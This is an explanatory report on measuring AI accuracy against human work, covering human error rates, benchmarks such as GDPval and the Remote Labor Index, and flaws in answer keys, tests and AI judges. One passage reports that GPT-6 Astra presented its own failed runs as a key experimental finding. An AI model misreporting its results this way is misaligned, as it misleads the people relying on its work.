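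In an office, the most important choice is often whether to measure one person's work or work that someone else has checked. In *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2025) studied billing codes for 100 brain tumour operations at a German hospital, where the surgeon enters the codes first and a professional coder then revises them. They compared both sets of codes with those from CodeMedic, a version of OpenAI's GPT adapted for medical coding, using two standards. "Sufficient" coding has the right codes for the procedure and the surgical approach, and no codes that the report doesn't support. "Optimal" coding also includes every additional code that could raise the hospital's payment.

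| Who assigned the codes | Sufficient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 99% | 69% |
| Professional coders, revising the surgeons' codes | 100% | 94% |
| CodeMedic | 89% | 83% |

The hospital bills with the surgeons' codes after coders revise them, so a pipeline that replaced the whole process would have to match the revised codes' 94% rate of optimal coding. CodeMedic reached 83%. A seller could truthfully advertise that this beat the surgeons' 69%, but that was the surgeons' rate before revision. A pipeline that replaced only the surgeons' part would leave the coders with different errors to catch. Most of the surgeons' errors were missing or inaccurate codes for neuromonitoring, the tracking of nerve function during surgery, and the coders almost always corrected these from the case file. CodeMedic more often got the main procedure wrong.

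The comparison with surgeons has another weakness. The hospital's surgical reports do not routinely record neuromonitoring, so the researchers gave the models an extra note whenever surgeons had used it. This was reasonable because the models could not have known otherwise, but it helped them with the item that accounted for 84% of the surgeons' errors. The researchers ran the test in early 2025 and current models may do much better, but anyone repeating it would still have to choose between the same two human baselines.

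### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor hires professionals to write and solve test tasks for AI. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) describes how Mercor gave 12 accountants four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company finalises its accounts for the month. For each scenario, the accountants had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The study calls them junior accountants, though all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years of experience.

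Without AI, the accountants averaged about 37% accuracy. Individual results ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes for each. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the accountants' average in spring 2025.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence behind most claims of human-level accuracy. Mercor paid qualified people to do the same tasks instead of assuming how well they would do. The models beat the best participant, so the conclusion does not depend on whether "human level" means the average or the best of the group. The gap between 37% and 100% is also too large to explain by an unlucky choice of 12 accountants.

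The 37% is nevertheless a poor estimate of how accurately accountants close the books at work, because the tasks and the scoring made a low score likely. Mercor made the scenarios by simplifying tasks that had been designed to stump AI models and had come to include many easily missed requirements that compounded one another. If eight of the ten figures in a table depend on one expense, an accountant who overlooks that expense and does everything else correctly scores 20%. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%, so the result was close to what they had predicted.

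The accountants also worked without colleagues and had no history with the company whose books they were closing. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. An accountant who closes the same company's books every month knows where last month's problems were and can ask about an odd figure. Opus 5 had no colleagues or history with the company either, so the comparison was a fair test of who handles an unfamiliar set of files better. It does not show that Opus 5 would beat an accounting department whose members know the business and check one another's work. Barton says much the same, and adds that the tasks left out client communication and knowing which questions to ask.

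Opus 5's perfect score also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. By the calculation used earlier for severe errors, 20 successes in 20 independent attempts rule out only failure rates above about 14%. But the 20 attempts covered only four scenarios. If a model either always solves a given scenario or never does, only four results are independent, and the limit rises to about 53%. In that case, Opus 5 could fail on half of all similar scenarios and still have about a 6% chance of passing these four.

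The truth probably lies between these two limits, and leading models do fail on harder tasks of the same type. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5, met an average of 56.4% of the grading criteria on the full-difficulty benchmark from which Mercor took the four scenarios. The human average also comes from only four scenarios, and another four might have given a very different figure.

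Mercor calculated that accountants cost $10.35 for each grading criterion they met, compared with $0.21 for Opus 5, which makes accountants 49 times as expensive. That ratio is partly due to the accountants' low accuracy, because Mercor divided their wages by only the criteria they met. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times as much as Opus 5. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reported $10.35 as the cost for an accountant to complete a whole "benchmark", which is far too low.

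Barton says Mercor originally planned to study how much AI helps accountants. The models scored perfectly on their own, which left no room to measure improvement, so Mercor compared them with unassisted accountants instead. Changing the question after seeing the results would be a serious problem if the gap were small, but it is large. The more important consequence of the change is that Mercor didn't measure whether an accountant with AI would have added anything on less structured work.

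### How often people are wrong

The opposite mistake is to assume that people would get everything right. Kern and colleagues write that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would", which treats a professional's score as 100%. Yet licensed accountants averaged 37% on simplified versions of such tasks. More than 40 experienced professionals wrote and solved the full tasks. Barton notes that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. A score of 56% may be far below what the 40-plus professionals could achieve together and still above what one accountant would achieve alone. GDPval instead compares AI output with work that an expert produced, which can also contain errors.

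Researchers have measured human error in some kinds of routine work for decades. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data into a database, about 0.29% of the fields were wrong. When people had to find the information in medical records and interpret it, 6.57% of the fields were wrong, and individual results ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%.

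These are errors per field, and a record usually has many fields. If errors are independent, a typist with a 0.29% error rate gets all ten fields of a record right about 97% of the time, the same accuracy as the clerks in the invoice example. Someone extracting ten fields from medical records at the higher rate gets all of them right only about half the time. A seller can make either side look far better by comparing its pipeline's error rate per field with people's error rate per record, or the reverse. Garza and colleagues warn that counting errors differently can by itself change the rate by a factor of two or more.

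Adding a second person reduces errors less than simple arithmetic suggests. In double data entry, two people type the same data and a third resolves any differences. If the first two made independent errors and the third were always right, an error rate of 0.29% would fall to about 0.001%. Garza and colleagues found a rate of 0.14% for double entry. They combined different studies, so part of the difference may come from the data, but people also tend to make mistakes on the same illegible or ambiguous entries.

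Garza and colleagues also cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. In the earlier example, the pipeline produces 1,000 wrong invoices a month and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten. A reviewer who missed 30% would leave 300 errors, the same number the clerks make without AI.

Error rates rise further when the work takes judgment. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, cite error rates of 3% to 30% for medical coders, depending on the complexity of the case. For complex cases, agreement between coders can be as low as 60–80%. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% for single reviewers who extract data from published studies. When its researchers audited their own staff's labels for whether a study shared its data, they corrected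 about a third of those they checked. The staff had mostly disagreed about what counted as sharing rather than overlooked something.

Human error is so common here that a pipeline can make many mistakes and still be more accurate than people. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested a pipeline that helps produce systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical question. In the usual process, two people screen the studies, and they found 81.7% of the relevant ones. The pipeline found 96.7%, and it correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 98.1% for people. According to the project's own page, it also extracted data from the studies with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. This result is more convincing than a win over one person because the baseline had two people checking the same studies.

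*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with a weaker baseline. Its pipeline extracted 16 pieces of information from the records of 91 eye surgery patients with 94% accuracy, compared with 83% for one clinician doing the same work by hand. The researchers took the consensus of three other reviewers as the correct answer, so that panel would have scored 100% by definition, and the study could not have shown the pipeline beating it.

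Published error rates for people run from a fraction of a percent to more than 40%, so a seller can find one that almost any pipeline would beat. A company that wants to replace its invoice clerks needs an error rate for its own process. It could randomly sample invoices that the clerks handled in an ordinary month, before anyone knew about a test, so that nobody had taken extra care. Two accountants who had not seen the clerks' decisions would work out the correct result for each invoice, and a third would settle their disagreements. The pipeline would then process the same invoices using only the information the clerks had at the time.

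## Benchmarks of professional work

A company that hasn't measured its own staff may rely on published benchmarks, in which researchers give many AI systems the same set of professional tasks. The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did at least as well as an expert in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks use different tasks and their graders answer different questions.

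### Blind comparison with an expert's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a report or a slide deck. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the requests and produced the deliverables, and at least three people reviewed each task. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete a task.

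Experts graded AI output on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

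The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work at least as good as the person's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in 2025, at 47.6%. The rate for OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues first described the best result as "just over half" the tasks, then corrected this to "just under half" in a later version of the paper.

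The test was too small to show whether the true rate is above or below 50%. The 1,980 comparisons are clustered, with nine on each task. The 95% interval around 47.6% would extend about two points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and about seven points if all nine on a task always had the same result. Each occupation has only five tasks, so a high score for one occupation is weak evidence about that occupation.

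The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's style could have favoured or penalised it.

Scores rose quickly after the first results, and OpenAI's newest model had reached 70.9% by December 2025 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). OpenAI has since moved to a second version, GDPval v2. A new version can change the tasks, the graders or the human work used for comparison, so buyers should not read scores from the two versions as one trend.

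According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate benchmark of that name, which compares models' deliverables on the 220 public GDPval tasks with one another and uses human work to anchor the scale. A model can rank first without matching the experts, because its rank depends on how good the other models are.

### Why a win-or-tie rate is not an accuracy rate

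Graders choose the better of two deliverables, one from an expert and one from the AI, without deciding whether either is correct. The AI can therefore win with a wrong answer if the expert made a more serious mistake, or lose with a correct answer if the expert's is also correct and has better-looking slides.

In the invoice example, suppose graders compare the pipeline's work with that of the clerks, who get 97% of invoices right. The graders prefer a correct result to a wrong one, and choose the neater layout when both are right or both are wrong. A pipeline that gets 90% right and always has the neater layout loses only when it is wrong and the clerk is right. If errors are independent, that happens on 9.7% of invoices (0.10 × 0.97), so the pipeline wins on about 90%, although it makes more than three times as many errors as the clerks. A more accurate pipeline that gets 99% right but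 always has the clumsier layout wins on only about 3%, because it wins only when it is right and the clerk is wrong.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% indicates equal quality only if there are no ties, and that threshold rises with the share of ties. If two workers are equally good and graders call 20% of comparisons ties, each wins 40% and so wins or ties 60%. At 70.9%, the AI loses 29.1% of comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses only if ties make up less than about 42%. A seller who quotes a win-or-tie rate should give the wins and ties separately.

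Presentation affected win rates on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and that formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost. They then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, mostly about fonts, layout and checking how files looked. The prompt eliminated stray black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from more careful work in general, but better formatting would be of little benefit to a company that needs the right number in a payment file.

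Win rates also varied widely by file type. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint files. Attractive formatting may explain some of the gap, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations and may have been harder for AI.

In the later version of the paper, an AI model sorted graders' reasons for their choices into categories. Graders cited factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables and 2.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's, and broken formatting in 5.1% of GPT-5's. These figures count only errors that a grader noticed and mentioned when explaining a preference, so they don't show that 97.8% of GPT-5's deliverables were free of factual errors. A grader who rejected a report for missing a required section had no reason to check every figure in the rest.

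### How bad the losing work was

A loss can mean anything from dull prose to a dangerous recommendation, so the researchers asked other experts to rate the severity of a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and about 26% as bad and unfit for use. The most common rating was acceptable but worse than the expert's work. In 23% of ratings, the new expert judged GPT-5's deliverable to be better.

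GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic and about 18% were unusable, including the catastrophic ones. If every deliverable that won or tied was usable, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable. That is more than twice its win-or-tie rate, but still far too low for most unattended work.

These severity figures can't show whether GPT-5 was more or less dangerous than people, because nobody rated the experts' deliverables for severity. GPT-5's catastrophic rate of 1.8% would be nearly twice the experts' rate if theirs were 1%, but lower if theirs were 3%. The 1.8% may also be too low, because nobody rated the severity of errors in GPT-5's winning deliverables. A report can be better than the expert's in most respects and still contain a dangerous recommendation that the grader missed.

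Newer models lose less often, but their rate of catastrophic errors may not have fallen in proportion. If 3% of losing deliverables were still catastrophic at a win-or-tie rate of 70.9%, catastrophic failures would make up about 0.9% of all deliverables. The true figure could be lower if training removed the worst failures first, or higher if the remaining losses are mostly serious. Measuring it would require new ratings of the models' work, and preferably of the human work too.

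### Instructions and review time

GDPval requests contain everything the model needs, including where to find data in the reference files and what format to use. At work, finding these things out is often part of the job. GDPval also tested requests cut to 42% of their original length on average, which left out details such as where the data were and how to approach the task. GPT-5 clearly did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the task set, so its scores are not comparable with the main results. A seller that writes detailed instructions for each test case may be doing some of the work that the pipeline would have to do alone.

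GDPval is also the source of some striking figures on speed. An expert took 404 minutes on average for one of the 220 tasks, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which works out at about four and a half minutes. That comparison ignores quality and assumes that nobody reads the output. The researchers therefore also estimated the time when an expert reviews the AI's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

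expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time to do the whole task, and w the chance that the AI's work is good enough. For GPT-5, the total is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which reduces the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. If the expert instead keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough, the average is about 291 minutes, a 1.39-fold speedup. With the weaker GPT-4o, both methods took longer than having the expert do the task alone.

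A better model would improve these figures, but review time limits how much. If M and R stayed the same and w rose to 70.9%, one attempt followed by repair would be about 1.7 times as fast as the expert. Even if every deliverable were good enough, the process would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each one takes 109 minutes. To go faster, a company has to shorten the review or drop it, and dropping it requires evidence that the unreviewed work is good enough.

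The estimate may be too pessimistic, because reviewers would probably get faster with practice and the comparison leaves out the review that people's work often needs too. It is also too optimistic in assuming that reviewers recognise every inadequate deliverable and in assigning no cost to catastrophic mistakes. Either way, the paper argues for savings from AI with human oversight. A seller who uses the 90-fold figure to argue for removing the reviewer is combining the speed of unreviewed output with the quality of reviewed output. The later version of the paper also states that the results are not meant to justify personnel decisions such as firing.

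### Acceptance by a client

In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety built it from projects that freelancers had done on Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they started with 550 projects and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos, audio editing and data analysis. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of almost 29, and the median price was $200.

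Graders compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, knowing which is which. They judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three graders decide by majority vote whether each project is a fail, a pass or a better-than-pass. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so a video that is excellent for 50 of its 60 seconds and then breaks off counts the same as an empty file.

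Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between graders, compared with 71% between experts in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them. More AI work is now near the borderline, so agreement measured on current work would be more informative.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was first at 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

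A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. The July leaderboard included no confidence intervals, but if the projects are independent, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 runs from about 35% to 48%. The increase since launch is therefore much too large to be chance, as is the lead over second place. Second and third place differ by one project.

Some reports gave Fable 5's score in July as 16.1%, but The Decoder explained that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The score on all 240 would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, and almost 24% if it had passed them. The missing projects turned out to make little difference, but a seller that leaves out unfinished cases could hide many failures. Cases where the pipeline crashes or runs out of time belong in the total because the work still has to be done.

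Both the models and the setup they ran in improved. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which had higher prices and would otherwise have been cut off too often. The scores therefore measure whole pipelines, and the same model would probably do worse without the critic or the long running time.

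The $150 limit is also not far below $200, the median cost of a project done by a freelancer. The AI may spend less than the limit, and larger projects leave more room for savings, but an AI that uses most of the budget and then fails can cost more than it saves.

The overall 41.3% is an average across kinds of work with very different results, so it is of little use to a company that needs only logos or only floor plans. AI does best on sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, data retrieval and separating voices from music. It does worst on projects with many files that must be consistent, such as views of the same house from different sides.

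Short jobs are not necessarily safe to automate. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but in July they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The Center for AI Safety points out that the top score has doubled about every three months. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the score can't exceed 100%, so it can't double twice more from 41.3%. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, is alarmed by the speed of progress but stresses that 41.3% on selected freelance projects does not mean that AI will remove 41.3% of the world's jobs. The other 58.7% matters just as much for a claim about unattended work, because someone has to inspect every deliverable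 unless the company can tell which ones failed.

### Partial credit and full passes

Many benchmarks score work with a rubric, a list of criteria, and report the share that the AI meets. This share is much higher than the share of tasks the AI completes acceptably. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

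The missing 35% can include the most important part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It might still earn rubric points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, even though the report's conclusion would be wrong.

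Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. None of the AI output in BankerToolBench, an investment banking benchmark, was ready to go to a client either.

Part of the gap arises because failures on separate criteria add up, as errors do over the steps of a workflow. If an AI had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten necessary criteria, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time.

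The choice between these scores depends on whether someone reviews the output. Suppose one version of the invoice pipeline meets nine of ten criteria on every invoice and always fails the same one. Another meets all ten on 70% of invoices and returns a blank page for the rest. The first version scores 90% with partial credit and zero with full passes, while the second scores 70% on both. If a clerk reviews every invoice, the first version may be more useful, because it leaves one known item to correct. Without review, the first version is useless, but the second could handle 70% of invoices unattended, and a simple check for blank pages would send the others to a clerk.

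Counting only full passes can also be misleading. If one criterion requires a bold heading, an otherwise perfect result without one fails for a reason no customer would care about. When almost everything fails, as on the RLI in 2025, the pass rate can't show whether systems are getting better. RLI graders therefore also compare AI deliverables with one another, and these comparisons showed steady improvement while nearly every system's pass rate remained below 3%.

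Before anyone sees the output, a good rubric for unattended work would separate the criteria that a usable result must meet from those that are merely desirable. With partial credit, a pipeline that gets the supplier, the amount and the account right but pays a forged invoice would earn 75%, even though it has failed the task.

The three benchmarks with published figures use "100%" in different ways:

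| Benchmark | What the score counts | Top scores | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which the AI's work is at least as good as the expert's | 47.6% in the first results; 70.9% by December 2025 | Graders never prefer the expert's work |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects on which a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% in October 2025; 41.3% in November 2026 | Every project passes |
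| Epoch AI's own tasks | Criteria met | 65% in October 2026 | The AI meets every criterion for employees |

An average over many tasks can also hide a task that is ready for automation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also lowers the score and leaves out the best evidence for automation. A company deciding whether to automate charts needs the result for that task, though producing an acceptable chart "most of the time" would still not be reliable enough if nobody checks the charts.

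### When a low score says little about human level

A score of 41.3% on the RLI does not mean that the AI reached 41.3% of human performance, because no one has measured what a second freelancer would score on these projects. The original freelancers' work is the standard, so it passes by definition. The benchmark's builders also removed projects that were not of professional quality, whereas the AI's score includes its worst failures.

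If graders strictly applied the words "at least as well", a second freelancer as skilled as the first would not pass every time, because their work would be worse on some projects. With 20% ties, they would pass 60% of the time, for the same reason as on GDPval. In practice, graders may pass anything that a client would accept, which would bring the pass rate closer to 100%. The human level on the RLI is therefore probably well above 41.3%, but nobody knows by how much.

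The original freelancers may also have had information that the brief leaves out. The benchmark excludes work that depends on direct contact with the client, but a freelancer who had worked for similar clients would know what they usually want. GDPval has a related problem, because the experts who produced the deliverables also wrote the requests and knew what they meant. Another expert working only from the request might miss some of what was meant, just as the AI does.

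The uncertainty is greater when a benchmark scores work against a rubric and nobody has attempted the tasks under test conditions, because people may score far below 100%, as Mercor's accountants did. Epoch's standard is closer to real work because it describes what the organisation accepts from its staff. But employees would not score 100% either if their first drafts are often returned for revision. An AI draft that needs revision would then be inadequate for use without human review, but not necessarily worse than a person's first draft.

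A low full-pass rate can show that AI work should not go out unchecked without showing whether AI does as well as a person. Output that no client would accept is not ready to send, however badly people would have done. But if people also fail, having them do the work without review does not solve the problem.

The RLI's builders could measure the human level by hiring a second freelancer for each project and mixing the results, unlabeled, with the AI's. The original freelancers earned about $144,000 for all 240 projects, so repeating them all would cost about that much, plus grading. Repeating a random quarter of the projects would cost roughly $36,000 and estimate the human pass rate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether people score closer to 60% or to 100%.

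## Errors in the grading

Every accuracy figure depends on some procedure for deciding what is correct, and that procedure also produces errors. Suppose the company tests its pipeline by comparing it with the clerks' past decisions. The clerks got 97% of invoices right, so a flawless pipeline would match them on 97%. A pipeline that gets only 97% right, and so gets 300 invoices a month wrong, would get the same score if half of its errors repeated the clerks' mistakes.

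Evaluators can compare a result with an answer key, run an automatic test on it, ask an expert, or use an AI judge, a language model that grades the output. Answer keys contain wrong answers, automatic tests check only part of what matters, experts disagree, and AI judges can be too lenient or too strict.

### Faulty answer keys

In the benchmark tau-bench, AI agents act as customer service staff who issue refunds and change bookings. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If correct work failed all 24, a flawless agent would score 52%.

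Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Every agent's measured accuracy was higher on the sound tasks. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, also improved noticeably. For example, an agent that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if a faulty answer key marks it wrong on the other 24 tasks, it appears to succeed only 47% of the time and looks badly overconfident. A company that wants to send a clerk only the invoices the agent is unsure about could therefore reject a useful confidence score.

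Errors in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, fixed a scoring fault that had inflated some models' results. It also repaired invalid tasks, and strong models then scored substantially higher on them.

How evaluators look for grading errors affects which kind they find. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reads the record of a failed run on an airline task, along with the airline's policy and the answer key. To decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, the model checks whether the agent broke a written rule, then whether it reasonably followed the customer's instructions. This is a sensible way to find unfair tasks, but because it skips runs that passed, it can't find wrong work that the key accepts. If a seller rechecks only its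 pipeline's failures, the corrections can raise the score but not lower it.

Faulty answer keys are common in other fields too. *SALUS* (2026) examined two benchmarks that test whether AI can turn ordinary questions into database queries. It estimated that about 37% of the tasks in BIRD contained errors, even after a November 2025 update, as did 27% of those in Spider. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels of an image benchmark raised the best model's accuracy from 42.2% to 55.5%. None of the top ten models moved more than one place in the ranking, so the faulty labels were good enough for choosing a model, but they understated the best model's accuracy by 13 points. Even a correct key is of little use if the answers leaked into a model's training data.

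### Work that passes automatic tests

An automatic test might check that an invoice's lines add up to its total and that the supplier is on the company's list, but it would still pass a forged invoice in a real supplier's name.

The best evidence on this problem comes from software, because programmers have long used automatic tests and people also decide whether to accept the code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

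The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem. The opposite mistake, failing an acceptable change, was rare. Maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of those problems.

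METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores with this adjustment, and 35 points below them without it.

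The unadjusted gap is more relevant to whether AI code can be released without review, because it counts every change that a maintainer would have stopped. The adjusted gap is closer to a comparison with people, but the comparison is unfair, as METR warns, because the human changes were usually final versions that programmers had revised after feedback, while the AI had one attempt. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the model in the example could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

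The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and maintainers may accept code from current models more often. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found the same kind of gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 harder tasks, but reviewers found problems in its code that would have kept maintainers from accepting it.

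### When experts disagree

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so an expert's verdict isn't a fixed standard either. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among investment bankers. Two experienced bankers graded AI work on 13 tasks against rubrics with a total of 1,356 criteria. Although each criterion was pass or fail, the two agreed on only 84.6% of them. Agreement can be lower when experts judge whole deliverables. On GDPval, it was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automatic grader.

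Disagreement between experts limits how high a flawless grader or pipeline can score. If the two bankers are equally accurate and make independent errors, agreement of 84.6% means that each is right about 92% of the time, since they agree when both are right (0.92 × 0.92) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.08). A perfect grader would then agree with either banker on only about 92% of criteria. Similarly, a flawless pipeline scores 92% if an evaluator grades it against the answers of an expert who is right 92% of the time. A pipeline that scores higher must be repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

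Having a third expert settle disagreements, as BankerToolBench does, raises this limit but doesn't catch mistakes that the first two share. In another part of the study, bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose the better one. Many later acknowledged that they had forgotten critical checks, such as whether the values in a spreadsheet came from formulas. In one task, an AI built a company merger model with fixed numbers instead of formulas, so changing the purchase price changed nothing else. Two bankers who looked only at the numbers could both wrongly judge the work to be good.

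A detailed rubric reduces oversights in grading because it requires graders to make every check. Later events can be better evidence than any opinion. For example, if a supplier confirms that it never sent an invoice, paying it was wrong, no matter how many accountants approved it.

### AI judges

Experts take a long time to grade complex work, so many benchmarks use AI judges instead. BankerToolBench's judge agreed with the bankers' final verdicts on 88.2% of criteria. One banker agreed with those verdicts on 90.9% of criteria and the other on 85.8%, so the judge falls between them. The bankers agreed with each other on 84.6% of criteria, but that figure isn't comparable with the judge's 88.2% because it doesn't measure agreement with the final verdicts.

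An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the judge errs. This judge passed 93.3% of the criteria that the AI's work met, but also 18.6% of those it did not meet. On criteria about following instructions, it passed 39.6% of the unmet ones. The AI work in this sample met about 57% of the criteria and the judge passed about 61%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, work that met only 20% of the criteria would score 34% and work that met 95% would score about 90%, so the judge would understate the difference between weak and strong systems.

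*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI judge for its benchmark of hospital paperwork, such as requests for an insurer's approval. The judge graded 521 of the benchmark's 1,698 subtasks, and software checked the rest. Two people independently reviewed each of 60 AI-graded subtasks. The reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, and with the judge equally often. These rates imply that the judge contradicted only two of the 56 verdicts on which the reviewers agreed.

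That is a good result, but two errors in 56 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 12%, and all 60 subtasks came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Small error rates matter because an agent must pass every subtask to complete a task, and the AI judge grades about four subtasks in the average task. If the judge wrongly failed 3.6% of correct subtasks, and its errors were independent, a flawless agent would pass only about 87% of tasks. If it wrongly failed 12%, the agent would pass about 61%.

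A judge can also be too strict. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that operate a computer can recover from their own mistakes. Human graders passed 25.0% of 80 tasks, and the AI judge passed 18.8%. The judge never passed a task that the human graders failed, but it failed five of the 20 that they passed. It still agreed with them on 94% of tasks, about the same rate as HealthAdminBench's judge, because most tasks were clear failures. The judge may have been strict because it was instructed not to accept an agent's final statement without supporting evidence in the record.

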